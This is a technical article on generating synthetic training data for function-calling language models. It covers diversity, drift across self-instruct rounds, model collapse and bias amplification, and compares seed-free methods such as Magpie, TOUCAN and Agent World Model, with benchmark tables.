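| BFCL category | Cases | Greedy method | ToolACE | APIGen | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 400 | 82.0 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 50.0 |
| Parallel | 200 | 82.0 | 77.5 | 72.5 | 48.5 |
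| Multiple | 200 | 91.0 | 79.0 | 82.0 | 53.0 |
| Parallel multiple | 200 | 80.0 | 55.0 | 83.5 | 34.5 |
| Irrelevant requests | 240 | 92.9 | 95.4 | 97.5 | 1.3 |
| All | 1,240 | 85.2 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 38.3 |

The lead of more than seven points is statistically significant and fits the GSM8K experiment, in which more diverse data also produced better students. But the results by category suggest that wording and arguments explain only part of the lead. More than half of the lead over ToolACE comes from the parallel-multiple cases, where the ToolACE student wrote the wrong number of calls 36% of the time, which looks more like a weakness in call structure. Most of the lead over APIGen comes from simple calls. The APIGen student had done very poorly with the shared training settings, so the team gave it a lower learning rate after trying a handful of alternatives.

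The datasets also differ in other ways, including how the team chose the unused tools in each example. Isolating the effect of variety would require training a student on data from the same pipeline without the diversity steps. Greenstein and colleagues compared one round of request writing with several, and several rounds produced more varied requests on most measures. But they did not train students on the two versions.

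The student trained on the new data made an unnecessary call in 17 of the 240 cases with irrelevant requests, compared with 11 for ToolACE and 6 for APIGen. When a user asked about traffic laws in Texas, for example, it called a function that searches for lawsuits. Learning to connect loosely worded requests to functions may also make a student more likely to call one that doesn't fit.

Greenstein and colleagues also tested the student models on requests from the other datasets. On APIGen's requests, the student trained on the new data answered 73.2% correctly, compared with 69.0% for the ToolACE student. On ToolACE's requests, it answered 67.0% correctly, compared with 63.2% for the APIGen student, although the APIGen student did better on parallel calls. All this evidence comes from single-turn English requests. Greenstein and colleagues avoided generating tens of thousands of examples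 because of the cost, so nobody knows whether the advantage would last at the size of the full ToolACE and APIGen datasets.

### When variety becomes unrealistic

Values can be distinct and still be odd. The usernames in the new data include "ironMan", "Daredevil" and "StarLord852", and many others follow one pattern, such as "GamerGal_987" and "Explorer_321". Each counts as new, although a reader would quickly recognize the formula. The list of currencies contains a few dates because the program grouped some date parameters with the currency ones.

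Combinations of argument values cause more trouble than single values. Ten guests and one room are each plausible in a hotel booking, but not together, and the same is true of a business-class seat and a budget airline. The pipeline therefore shows the model the values already chosen for a call before the model fills in the next one. When Greenstein and colleagues optimized the arguments of every function in examples with several calls, diversity rose, but implausible combinations became too common. They now optimize one function per example and have a model choose matching values for the other functions.

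Varied wording can also change what the user is asking for. One published set has five requests for the same call, which looks up a software engineer's salary in Melbourne. The shortest asks for the average salary. Another asks about the general mood among current employees, which a function named getSalaryBenchmark probably can't report. The student would learn to treat that call as a complete answer.

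Entropy is also highest when every currency appears equally often, but real users mention dollars far more often than Bulgarian leva. Extra examples of rare currencies are probably useful for training, since the student model has to copy whichever currency the user names. But they would be misleading in a test meant to predict how often an assistant succeeds with real users.

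## Do the examples drift from the seeds as the loop repeats?

Because a self-instruct pipeline reuses accepted examples in its prompts, errors or quirks could spread as the dataset grows. This drift is often confused with model collapse, which comes from a different loop.

In prompt feedback, generated examples are added to later prompts within a single run, and the generator's weights stay the same. In retraining, developers train a model on generated data, use it to generate the next dataset, and train another model on that dataset. Self-Instruct uses prompt feedback but trains its model only once, at the end. A developer who then uses the trained model to generate a second dataset is using both loops.

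### A simple model of prompt feedback

A made-up model, with invented numbers, illustrates how faults could build up. Suppose every prompt contains eight examples. Of these, g are generated and the others are faultless human seeds. If x is the share of faulty examples in one round of output, the share in the next round is

x′ = e + s(g/8)x,

where e is the share of faulty examples that the generator writes from clean prompts and s is the strength of imitation. At s = 0 the generator ignores faults in its prompt, and at higher values it copies them more often. The share stops changing when x′ equals x, which happens at

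x = e / (1 − s·g/8).

With e = 5% and s = 0.8, and only human seeds in the prompts of the first round, the share of faulty output develops like this:

| Round | Two generated examples per prompt | Eight generated examples per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| 3 | 6.2% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 6.25% | 22.3% |
| Limit | 6.25% | 25.0% |

Self-Instruct has the safer mix, with six human-written instructions in every prompt. With this mix, the limit also depends little on s, which nobody knows in advance. With its two generated examples, the limit would be only 6.7% even if s were 1. With eight generated examples, raising s from 0.8 to 0.95 would raise the limit from 25% to 100%.

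The protection depends on reserving places in each prompt for human examples. If Self-Instruct had drawn all eight instructions at random from its final pool of 175 human and 52,445 generated ones, only about one prompt in 38 would have included a human-written instruction. The same dilution can happen in any pipeline that adds accepted examples to its seed set, as APIGen does, unless it favors the original seeds when sampling.

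A filter also helps. If it accepts every correct example and misses a share m of the faulty ones, the earlier formula for a semantic check gives a faulty share of mx / (1 − (1 − m)x) in the pool. This replaces x on the right side of the formula for x′. The long-run share of faulty output, before filtering, becomes:

| Generated examples per prompt | No filter | Filter misses half | Filter misses one in ten |
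|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.1% |
| 8 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 5.5% |

Even a mediocre filter prevents most of the buildup, but m differs by type of fault. With only a format check, guessed flight dates would still build up as if there were no filter. Including human-written seeds in each prompt also limits those faults, if the seeds are correct.

### Evidence that models copy faults

The value of s for function calls is unknown, but models do imitate errors in their prompts. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 models a wrong attempt at a problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On 21 hard competition problems in mathematics, one wrong attempt had these effects:

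| Model | No attempt shown | One wrong attempt shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% |

In a number puzzle, the models' new solutions resembled the structure of wrong attempts in the prompt, even when those attempts were labeled as wrong, though the strongest models copied much less. Accuracy fell most when every attempt in the prompt was wrong, while correct attempts generally helped, which favors mixing in reliable examples. However, a wrong attempt at the same problem is probably much more misleading than a faulty example of a different task, so these figures can't be used to estimate s.

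*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong et al., 2024) came closer to testing prompt feedback. Its pipeline trains a student model, finds the training examples the student gets wrong, and has GPT-3.5 write a similar new example for each. It adds the new examples to the training data and repeats the process ten times. The standard version bases new examples only on the original seeds, while the other version can also base them on generated examples.

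| Task, with 100 seeds | Models for new examples | Examples generated | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Seeds only | 471 | 23.75% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Seeds and generated examples | 4,302 | 18.32% |
| Legal questions (CaseHOLD) | Seeds only | 198 | 64.50% |
| Legal questions (CaseHOLD) | Seeds and generated examples | 351 | 63.75% |

In mathematics, nine times as much generated data produced a worse student model. Lee and colleagues had noticed logical errors in some generated examples, and they chose to generate new examples only from the seeds partly to keep these errors from spreading. Their way of choosing examples probably made the problem worse because, like choosing high-loss seeds, it risks picking out wrong answers. An ordinary self-instruct loop doesn't select examples that the student gets wrong. The amounts of data also differ,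 and the gap on legal questions is less than a point.

### Where the examples drift to

A result about iterated learning, in which each learner studies the output of the one before, suggests where a closed loop would end up. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applies it to language models. The learners follow Bayes' rule,

p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) p(h),

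where d stands for the examples a learner sees, h for a rule that might explain them, and p(h) for how strongly the learner inclined toward that rule beforehand. Each learner picks a rule according to these probabilities, writes new examples that follow it, and passes on only those examples. In the long run, each rule appears with the frequency p(h), whatever examples started the chain.

Suppose that when a flight date is missing, a generator by default guesses it 80% of the time and asks for it 20% of the time. Seeds that always ask would lead it to ask at first. But if each round's prompt contained only the previous round's output, the seeds' influence would fade until the generator guessed in 80% of rounds. Including six human examples in every prompt prevents this because no round relies only on generated output.

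Real generators only approximate Bayesian learners, but the theory fits the earlier evidence that a generator's habits are present in every prompt. It also suggests that drift would move toward those habits rather than in a random direction.

### Model collapse

Retraining changes the generator itself. In *Context Collapse*, Ott (2026) credits Ilia Shumailov and colleagues with formalizing the term "model collapse" in 2024, after they trained successive models on the output of earlier ones. At first the models underrepresented rare patterns while their average performance seemed stable. Later their output narrowed, and in extreme cases they produced nonsense.

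Rare cases disappear first because every dataset is a finite sample. If one travel request in 1,000 involves a guide dog and each model generates 1,000 requests for the next, there is a 37% chance that the next dataset contains no guide dog, even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data. A model trained only on that dataset could not bring the topic back. The chance that the topic has disappeared rises to 73% after five generations and 84% after ten. Sampling settings that favor likely text would speed up the loss.

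This illustration exaggerates the danger for function calling, because the student is usually a pretrained model whose training data already mentioned guide dogs. Self-Instruct also keeps every accepted example in its pool, so later rounds don't remove rare requests.

### Does keeping human data prevent collapse?

The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that developers can keep the old data each round. Ott proved that in two mathematical stand-ins for a language model, linear regression and fitting a bell curve, collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or remain in use. According to *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), research on image generators likewise found that only loops with enough human data avoided collapse.

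It is still unclear how much real data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says collapse typically appears within a few generations without enough fresh real data, and is inevitable without any. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also says that enough human data can prevent collapse, but cites evidence that small, fixed shares do not.

Other recent experiments suggest that collapse is less automatic. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters improved on every test over nine generations, though the gains gradually shrank. The method, KITE, generates text whose predictability varies more, as it does in human writing. In the same paper, repeated training on ordinary high-temperature output made models steadily worse at predicting human-written text over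 five rounds. How the data are generated can therefore matter as much as the number of rounds.

Filtering can matter too. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested two 7-billion-parameter models over ten generations, each time fine-tuning the original base model on up to 50,000 passages written by the previous generation. One measure was the correlation between similarity in sentence structure and similarity in meaning. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

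Guo and colleagues repeated this with starting passages built from perfectly regular grammar. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.54, then fell to 0.33, so cleaner starting data did not prevent the decline. Neither did keeping a random 70% of the passages in each generation. The score held up only when they kept the 70% that a larger model rated highest on whether a reader could recover the content. For function calling, this favors checking whether each request matches its call over discarding examples at random.

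Retraining might also strengthen an existing habit, but Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* that this rarely happens in supervised fine-tuning. They used a small set of examples to give models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism or flattery. They then trained each later model from the original weights on its predecessor's answers. Most traits faded or stayed the same. With enough examples per round, one trait lasted for 20 rounds without growing, so a standard set by the first examples can also survive repeated retraining.

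The exceptions were sensitive to small changes. Superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples but faded almost to zero with 26. When it grew, the answers eventually became strings of lucky emojis. Traits grew reliably only when Roe and colleagues kept updating the same weights and used preference training to favor the latest model's answers over the original model's. If this carries over to function calling, a habit of guessing arguments is more likely to grow in an assistant that developers keep updating on its own preferred calls than in students trained afresh.

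### A study of bias over five rounds

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, found stronger evidence of amplification. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. They then had the model generate new biographies and trained it on them, five times in a row, with no quality filter.

They compared two ways of using human text. In seeded continuation, the model receives the first 30 tokens of a real biography and writes the rest, so "seed" here means the opening of a text rather than a finished example. In few-shot generation, which is closer to self-instruct, the prompt contains three complete human biographies from the same profession, drawn anew each time, and the model writes another.

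To measure bias, they had the model choose between two professions for each of about 19,600 real biographies. For each profession, they subtracted the model's accuracy on women's biographies from its accuracy on men's. The gap in the table is the root mean square of these differences, in percentage points. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. After training on the human biographies alone, the gap was 13.2 and the MMLU score was 42.1.

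| Generation method | Each round starts from | Gap after rounds 1 to 5 | Final MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded continuation | The previous model | 15.8, 15.4, 15.9, 20.4, 19.4 | 32.1 |
| Few-shot | The previous model | 16.4, 18.8, 15.6, 13.9, 13.5 | 24.6 |
| Seeded continuation | The same model every time | 17.5, 17.4, 14.2, 18.3, 17.9 | 39.1 |
| Few-shot | The same model every time | 16.4, 16.4, 18.2, 19.7, 18.9 | 37.3 |

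In a control run, the model trained repeatedly on the human biographies instead, and the gap stayed between 11.3 and 13.2, so the generated text likely caused the increase. Much of the increase followed existing stereotypes. In the first row of the table, the model's advantage in recognizing female nurses over male ones grew from 9 to 43 points, and its advantage in recognizing male professors over female ones grew from 22 to 31.

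The gap in the second row falls because the model increasingly guesses, which makes it treat everyone more alike. This isn't an improvement. By the end, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, and its accuracy at choosing professions had dropped from 80% to 72%.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before general ability declines noticeably. The first round of seeded continuation supports this: the gap rose by 2.7 points while MMLU hardly changed. But the later drop in MMLU is not good evidence of collapse, because the control run on human text also fell to 34.6. They also point to improving perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text, but they calculated it on each round's own training data, so the improvement may only mean that the generated text became easier to predict.

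Proskurina and colleagues lengthened the human-written openings from 5 to 50 tokens, which reduced the generated share of each biography from 92% to 38%. Longer openings brought the continuations only slightly closer in meaning to human ones, and temperature had a larger effect. At low temperatures, the model's continuations stayed closer to the opening than human ones did. At a temperature of 1.2, they strayed further than human ones when the opening was long.

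However, the study varied the length of the human-written openings only when evaluating the generated text. All the seeded training runs used 30-token openings, so they can't show whether more human text would have slowed the growth of bias. At that length, almost half of each biography was human-written, and the gap still increased. It also increased when every few-shot prompt included three fresh human examples. Human examples that would limit prompt feedback may therefore do little to control changes in the model's weights. The study used one small model and reported one run per setting, and the gap often moved by several points between rounds, so the results can't establish which generation method is safer.

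### What drift would look like in function calls

Drift in a travel assistant's training data could appear in the arguments, the decision to make a call, or the choice of tools.

| Drift | Response in the seeds | Response in later rounds | What to count in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed arguments | Asks for the date of a flight to Paris | Searches for flights tomorrow | Calls among requests that lack a required value |
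| Needless calls | Answers "Thanks, that's all" with a short reply | Checks the weather again | Calls among requests that need none |
| Narrowing tool choice | Uses weather, search and booking about equally | Uses weather almost every time | The effective number of tools |

The effective number of tools is 2 to the power of the entropy of their shares of the calls. If a dataset uses three tools equally, the number is 3. If one tool accounts for 90% of the calls and the other two for 5% each, it falls to about 1.5.

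The first two counts can be misleading. If the generator gradually stops writing incomplete requests, guessed arguments will become rarer in the dataset even though the generator is no better at handling a missing date. Developers should therefore also track what share of each round's requests are incomplete and what share need no call.

These counts need a comparison set of human-written examples that never appear in a prompt. If they did, a generator that copied them would seem to match the human standard perfectly. The set should include incomplete and impossible requests, and reviewers should grade the human and generated examples together without knowing which are which. If they find faults in 3% of the human examples, a 3% fault rate among the generated ones is no sign of drift.

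A control run is also necessary because output can become repetitive even when generated examples are not fed back into the prompts. In Lingo and Chhajer's repeated prompting, the average distance in meaning between new ideas and their nearest predecessors fell to about a fifth of its starting value within 60 batches. A developer could run the same pipeline twice, once with generated examples in the prompts and once with human seeds only, and attribute only the difference between the runs to feedback. Lingo and Chhajer's measure of repetition, the share of late examples that nearly duplicate early ones, would work for this comparison too.

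Going by the simple model, reviewers would need about 50 examples from each run to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in faults from 5% to 25%, and about 5,300 from each run to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 6.25%. A small manual review can therefore catch severe drift, but it could not confirm that six human examples per prompt had prevented drift entirely.

Developers can also check whether the examples are becoming easier. Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, train a small model on a dataset and record, among other things, the average probability that it gives to each correct answer during training. They then compare generated and human-written data with Cliff's delta,

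δ = P(a > b) − P(a < b),

where a is the value for a randomly chosen generated example and b the value for a human one. If the generated example has the higher value in 70% of pairs and the lower in 30%, δ is 0.4. They did not study repeated rounds, but a δ that rises from round to round would suggest that the generator is retreating to simple, predictable requests.

The student's main test score is a poor substitute for such measures. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) reports that simple self-training pipelines consistently improved the skill they targeted while other skills declined unnoticed.

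No published study appears to measure how generated function calls drift from their seeds over successive rounds. The closest evidence comes from *LoopTool*, which tracks a student model's accuracy through repeated training, but not how faithful the examples stay to the seeds. Accuracy rose steadily when each round added new difficult examples and corrected faulty answers. When the student kept training on the same seed data, its improvement stalled by the second round and its accuracy fell after the third.

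## Are hand-written seeds still needed?

Keeping human-written seeds in every prompt limits drift, but a pipeline that never feeds its own examples back into its prompts doesn't need that protection. Several methods now use no seed examples, and others replace them with tool specifications or working software.

### The case against seeds

In *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a varied, carefully checked seed set takes a lot of work to build, and that generated examples inherit the style and subjects of the seeds. They also object that seeded methods waste some of the available text, because these methods usually treat every passage as an answer, even one that contains a question.

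The objection that seeds take too much effort to write depends on how many are needed. The seeded methods in their comparison train a model on the seeds, so they need between 750 and 8,000 finished pairs. Gorilla needed 18 seeds and Honovich and colleagues needed 15, because they used the seeds in prompts, where a seed only has to show the generator what to write. Someone who knows the tools could write 15 or 18 seeds in a day.

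The more serious objection is that hand-written seeds are narrow. Someone writing travel seeds will probably think of dates and destinations, but perhaps not of a passenger with a guide dog or a traveler who has already missed the flight. More seeds by the same author may not help much.

### Magpie: letting the model write the user's turn

Developers train chat models on conversations with a fixed layout, in which one marker opens the user's turn and another opens the assistant's. Normally a person writes the user's turn and the model continues after the assistant's marker. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model then writes a plausible user request and ends the turn. A program puts this request into an ordinary conversation, and the same model answers it.

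The prompt contains no seeds, instructions or specifications, so the request comes entirely from the model's weights and random sampling. Llama 3 8B Instruct produced 3 million examples this way at about $0.12 per 1,000, and the 70-billion-parameter version produced 1 million at about $1.10 per 1,000. The published requests range from a puzzle about three light switches to "How do you handle stress and overwhelm?"

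To compare the method with Self-Instruct, Xu, Jiang and colleagues used Llama 3 8B Instruct to generate 100,000 examples with each method, then trained the base Llama 3 8B model on each set.

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Magpie | 20.2% | 15.7% |

The scores measure how often a GPT judge preferred the student's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, with a correction for length on AlpacaEval 2. Xu, Jiang and colleagues found that the Self-Instruct requests mostly followed the patterns of the seeds, which supports the objection about narrowness. But the answers probably differed too, because the generator imitates the seeds' short answers in Self-Instruct, while in Magpie it answers as it would answer a user. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the requests from the effect of the answers.

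Magpie also has gaps. More than half of the requests from the larger model are for information, and few involve mathematics. A student trained on 300,000 of these examples scored 47.9% on GSM8K, compared with 71.7% for Meta's own instruction-tuned version. Adding 150,000 examples of mathematics, code and reasoning raised the score to 63.1%. To get such examples, the team wrote a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that described an assistant for mathematics problems and the questions its users would ask.

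A developer could put the travel assistant's tool specifications in the same place and let the model write the user's turn, but Xu, Jiang and colleagues did not test function calls. They found that a general system prompt made the requests easier and lowered their quality. The method also requires control over the exact text the model receives, which open-weight models allow.

### Cycle-Instruct: learning from unpaired text

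Magpie depends on a model that developers have already trained to chat. Shen and colleagues start from the plain Llama 3.1 8B model and a collection of text in which questions and answers are not matched up. Their method works as follows:

1. A program sorts the text into paragraphs with a question mark, which count as questions, and paragraphs without one, which count as answers. A model tidies up both kinds.
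2. One copy of the model writes an answer to each question.
3. A second copy learns to recover the original question from that generated answer.
4. The second copy writes a question for each original answer, and the first copy learns to recover the answer from it.

In steps 3 and 4, the generated text is always the input and the original text is always the target, so the models learn to produce text from the collection rather than repeat each other's mistakes. At the end, the method combines both kinds of pairs into a training set. An optional filter removes the roughly 5% of pairs whose original text the other model reconstructs worst.

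The seeded methods in the comparison start with 5%, 10% or 20% of the correct pairs and use them to train a model that fills in the missing halves. The seeds are either a random sample or a selection from clusters of similar examples. The table gives average scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, except for the medical data, where the average covers eight biomedical and chemistry subjects.

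| Data | Random seeds (5%, 10%, 20%) | Clustered seeds (5%, 10%, 20%) | Cycle-Instruct, filtered | All correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 50.8, 49.6, 50.0 | 50.0, 50.2, 50.6 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Dolly | 47.2, 46.9, 47.3 | 45.6, 46.6, 48.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Medical questions | 61.7, 62.7, 63.2 | 62.6, 62.3, 62.6 | 63.6 | 62.6 |
| Dialogue logs | 49.3, 49.2, 50.8 | 50.5, 50.0, 50.3 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
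| WikiHow articles | 49.4, 48.9, 49.6 | 48.0, 48.1, 48.7 | 51.1 | 51.0 |

Cycle-Instruct beat every seeded version on all five datasets. Shen and colleagues also conclude that adding clustered seeds gives steady gains, while adding random seeds gives erratic ones. The averages only partly support this. Scores rose at each step on three of the five datasets with clustered seeds and on one with random seeds, so clustering made the effect of adding seeds somewhat more predictable. But it did not make the students better overall, since random seeds had the higher average in nine of the 15 direct comparisons.

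The method also relied on more prepared text than "seed-free" suggests. For the first three datasets, the unpaired text came from question-and-answer pairs with one half removed. GPT-4 had written the answers in Alpaca-GPT4. For the dialogue logs and WikiHow, GPT-4o mini wrote the "correct" halves, so outscoring the last column there does not mean outscoring human work. The experiment shows that a model can do without questions matched to answers when it has plenty of good text of both kinds. A travel company may have many customer questions but is unlikely to have as many correct function calls.

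### QAQ: broad but noisy data

Without seeds, a generator can also write requests that nobody would make. *QAQ* (Lei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports examples from a programming dataset generated without seeds. One request asks how to "convert a gritty sulla matrix", and the answer repeats the invented terms and adds generic code. Another request is just "Hi!", and its answer begins with the stray word "compensated".

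Their method scores each example by how much the answer helps a model predict the request:

RMI = log PPL(Q) − log PPL(Q | A).

RMI stands for reverse mutual information, Q is the request and A is the answer. PPL is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. If the perplexity of a request falls from 20 to 5 when the model is given the answer, RMI is 1.39. If it rises from 20 to 21, RMI is −0.05, and the answer probably has little to do with the request. Very high scores are also suspicious, because the answer often merely repeats the request. The "sulla matrix" example scored 3.37 and "Hi!" scored −0.13.

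Lei and colleagues rank the examples by RMI among requests of similar perplexity, once with a strong model and once with a weak one. They keep the quarter of examples that rank highest with the strong model relative to the weak one. These examples are meant to make sense without being trivial. They test this on two seedless datasets, WarriorCoder and a programming version of Magpie, and measure the share of programming problems that each student solves.

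| Training data | WarriorCoder: HumanEval | WarriorCoder: MBPP | Magpie: HumanEval | Magpie: MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 78.1% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 62.4% |
| Random quarter | 73.8% | 68.5% | 72.6% | 63.8% |
| Quarter chosen by QAQ | 77.4% | 71.4% | 72.0% | 68.3% |

On WarriorCoder, training on the chosen quarter nearly matched training on the whole set, while training on a random quarter did not. On the Magpie data, a random quarter also matched the whole set, so much of that dataset was probably redundant. These results come from single runs, and the chosen quarter's lead over the random one on WarriorCoder is only six of HumanEval's 164 problems. Lei and colleagues show that seedless data benefit from selection, but not that seeds would have prevented the noise, because they did not test seeded data.

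This score would be a weak check on function calls, because a call can contain an invented argument and still make the request easy to predict. For example, a flight search with an invented date still contains "Rome" and "Paris", which are enough to predict a request for a flight between them.

### Generating tool scenarios from specifications alone

For function calling, a specification gives the generator much more to work with than an empty user turn. Agent Seer uses nothing else, although a developer can add sample tool outputs. Karumuri and colleagues built it to produce test scenarios for tools that have no usage data yet, and its four stages would also suit training data:

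1. A model expands each tool's specification with a fuller description, the role of each required parameter, the main use, and the kind of organization that would use it.
2. The model writes a scenario with a user request and an ordered list of calls, and explains why each call is needed.
3. It invents a result for every call.
4. It tries to split the scenario into several turns, with follow-up requests that mention names or numbers from the invented results.

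For the travel assistant, the second stage might produce a request for the cheapest flight to Paris, with a search and a booking. The third stage would generate made-up flights, and in the fourth stage the user might ask to switch to one of them.

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote 337 scenarios from the specifications of seven MCP servers. A stronger Gemini model gave the calls in these scenarios an average score of 0.911 out of 1. The arguments were again the weak point and were fully correct in only 42% of records. The server for Git, a system that tracks changes to software, had the lowest scores. Its tools have 11.2 parameters on average, almost all optional, and one parameter, "ref", has different meanings in different tools. In three scenarios, Flash Lite also used real Git commands that were not in the specification, so it drew on its general knowledge.

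Only 54 scenarios could be expanded into several turns. The pipeline also generates each result separately, so a flight number in the search result may not match the one in the booking. A second judge, from another model family, scored the calls similarly but the conversations lower, and there was no human review. Karumuri and colleagues did not train a student model on the scenarios, so DiGiT-TC, which also works from specifications alone, is better evidence that such data can improve a student model.

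### TOUCAN: running real tools

With working tools, a pipeline doesn't have to invent results. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025), in *TOUCAN*, began with about 2,800 MCP servers. They removed those that they could not reach remotely, that needed access keys or that failed on test questions, which left 495 servers with more than 2,000 tools. Their pipeline produces an example as follows:

1. One of five models reads the specifications and writes a request that needs between one and three tools. The published prompts contain rules but no finished examples. One rule, like Gorilla's, forbids naming the tool.
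2. Another model rates the request on six criteria, including realism, difficulty and whether someone could verify the answer.
3. One of three models tries to fulfill the request by calling the real tools. The record of its calls, their results and its final answer is called a trajectory.
4. Fixed rules remove trajectories with failed calls or no calls, and a judge rates the rest for completeness and unnecessary steps.

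This produced over 1.5 million trajectories, including extensions for unsolvable requests, different personas and longer conversations. Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues selected about 119,000 of the best ones, or 8%. Training on these raised the score of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the third version of BFCL from 61.7% to 70.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 55.1% to 58.3%.

The team also measured what the real tools contributed by training the 14-billion-parameter version on the basic data and then on sets that added one extension at a time.

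| Training data | BFCL V3, overall | Irrelevant requests handled correctly | BFCL V3, multi-turn | τ-bench, retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 68.5% | 19.8% | 44.5% |
| Basic data with real calls | 60.2% | 46.9% | 34.4% | 37.0% |
| Unsolvable requests added | 64.7% | 77.9% | 30.4% | 41.6% |
| Personas added | 64.6% | 75.5% | 32.5% | 43.7% |
| Longer conversations added | 65.1% | 76.0% | 35.3% | 48.5% |

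The basic data taught the student to complete longer tasks but also to make calls when it shouldn't, probably because the pipeline had removed every trajectory without a call. To correct this, the team shuffled the specifications so that requests no longer matched the available tools, then kept only the trajectories without calls. The two parts of the data therefore needed opposite filtering rules, and the pipeline could not have determined from tool results which rule to apply.

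Real results don't make a conversation realistic either. In one published trajectory, the user asks what a name such as "blockscout.eth" represents in a cryptocurrency transaction. The assistant explains it and also looks up the address behind the name. The user then asks for the address the assistant just gave.

### Building or simulating an environment

Real services are hard to use for reinforcement learning because a model may need thousands of attempts, each of which should start from the same state. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses GPT-5 to write synthetic services instead. Starting from 100 popular domain names, the pipeline generates 1,000 scenarios, such as an online shop, and ten tasks for each. It then writes a database with sample records, the tools that read and change it, and code that checks whether a task succeeded. If a program fails to run,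 GPT-5 receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

A travel environment built this way would contain flights, seats and bookings, and each booking would reduce the number of free seats. This keeps results consistent from one call to the next, while Agent Seer's results may be inconsistent because each is invented separately. The full set has 35,062 tools and cost about $57 per 100 environments. Wang, Xu and colleagues report that models trained only in these environments generalized well to three outside benchmarks.

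A language model decides whether the student completed the task, completed part of it or failed, or whether the environment was at fault. It bases this decision on the trajectory and the results of checking code that compares the database before and after the attempt. Wang, Xu and colleagues use this judge because generated software can time out or update its records incompletely, and a check by code alone might count such faults as the student's failures.

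Simia, the method in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), replaces the environment with a language model. The model receives the conversation so far, the tool specifications, the expected result format and a reference trajectory, and writes what the tool would have returned. To make data for supervised fine-tuning, the pipeline filters seed trajectories, has a model generate new ones from them and checks the output. A related method uses the simulated results for reinforcement learning. Simia's fine-tuning pipeline thus needs example trajectories but no live tools, the reverse of TOUCAN's requirements.

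### Where the human standards went

In most of these methods, people no longer write finished examples, but they still decide what a good one looks like.

| Method | Starting material | Where people set the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie | The marker that opens a user's turn | The chat model's earlier training, system prompts and filters |
| Cycle-Instruct | Unpaired questions and answers | The choice of text, the sorting rule and the rewriting prompts |
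| Agent Seer | Tool specifications | The specifications, the prompts and the judge's scoring rules |
| TOUCAN | Specifications and live servers | The choice of servers, the prompts, the rating criteria and the rules on calls |
| Agent World Model | 100 domain names | The rules for tasks, the instructions for writing checks, and the judge |
| Simia | Seed trajectories | The seeds themselves, the prompts and the final check |

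Magpie's standards are the hardest to see. Its generator can write good requests without seeds because Meta had already trained it on more than 10 million examples. In *ICON²*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) generate requests the same way but state their standards openly, in pairs of opposing system prompts for honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness and a general standard. They use the difference in the model's internal activity under the two prompts in each pair to help select requests and steer the model toward better and worse answers.

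Practical choices in building a dataset sometimes set a standard for how models behave. Agent World Model assumes that the user has already logged in, so its tasks provide no practice in handling access. TOUCAN, like MCP-Flow, leaves out servers that need access keys. Models trained on TOUCAN therefore probably see few tools that can spend a user's money or delete private files, where confirmation matters most.

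Moving standards out of the seeds can still help. A rule such as "ask if a required value is missing" applies to every tool, and people can read and change it without rewriting any examples. But someone has to judge individual cases to find out which rules are needed, as with When2Call.

### What running a call cannot decide

As in the Paris meeting example, the software that runs a call never receives the user's request. Suppose one user asks for a flight from Rome to Paris on December 12, and another asks for the same route without giving a date. If the assistant searches for December 12 both times, the booking system returns the same flights. Testing the second call against the booking system therefore cannot reveal that the date was invented.

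The four standards from the earlier travel seeds all have this problem:

| Standard | What running the call can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Take arguments only from what the user said | Whether the system accepts the date | Whether the user chose it |
| Ask when a required value is missing | That a call without a date fails | Whether to ask for the date or guess it |
| Make no call when no tool fits | Whether some other call runs | Whether that call helps the user |
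| Confirm before an irreversible action | Whether the booking went through | Whether the user approved it |

When a value is missing, filtering calls by whether they execute can even favor the wrong behavior. A search without a date returns an error, but one with a guessed date succeeds, so a pipeline that keeps whatever runs will tend to keep the guess.

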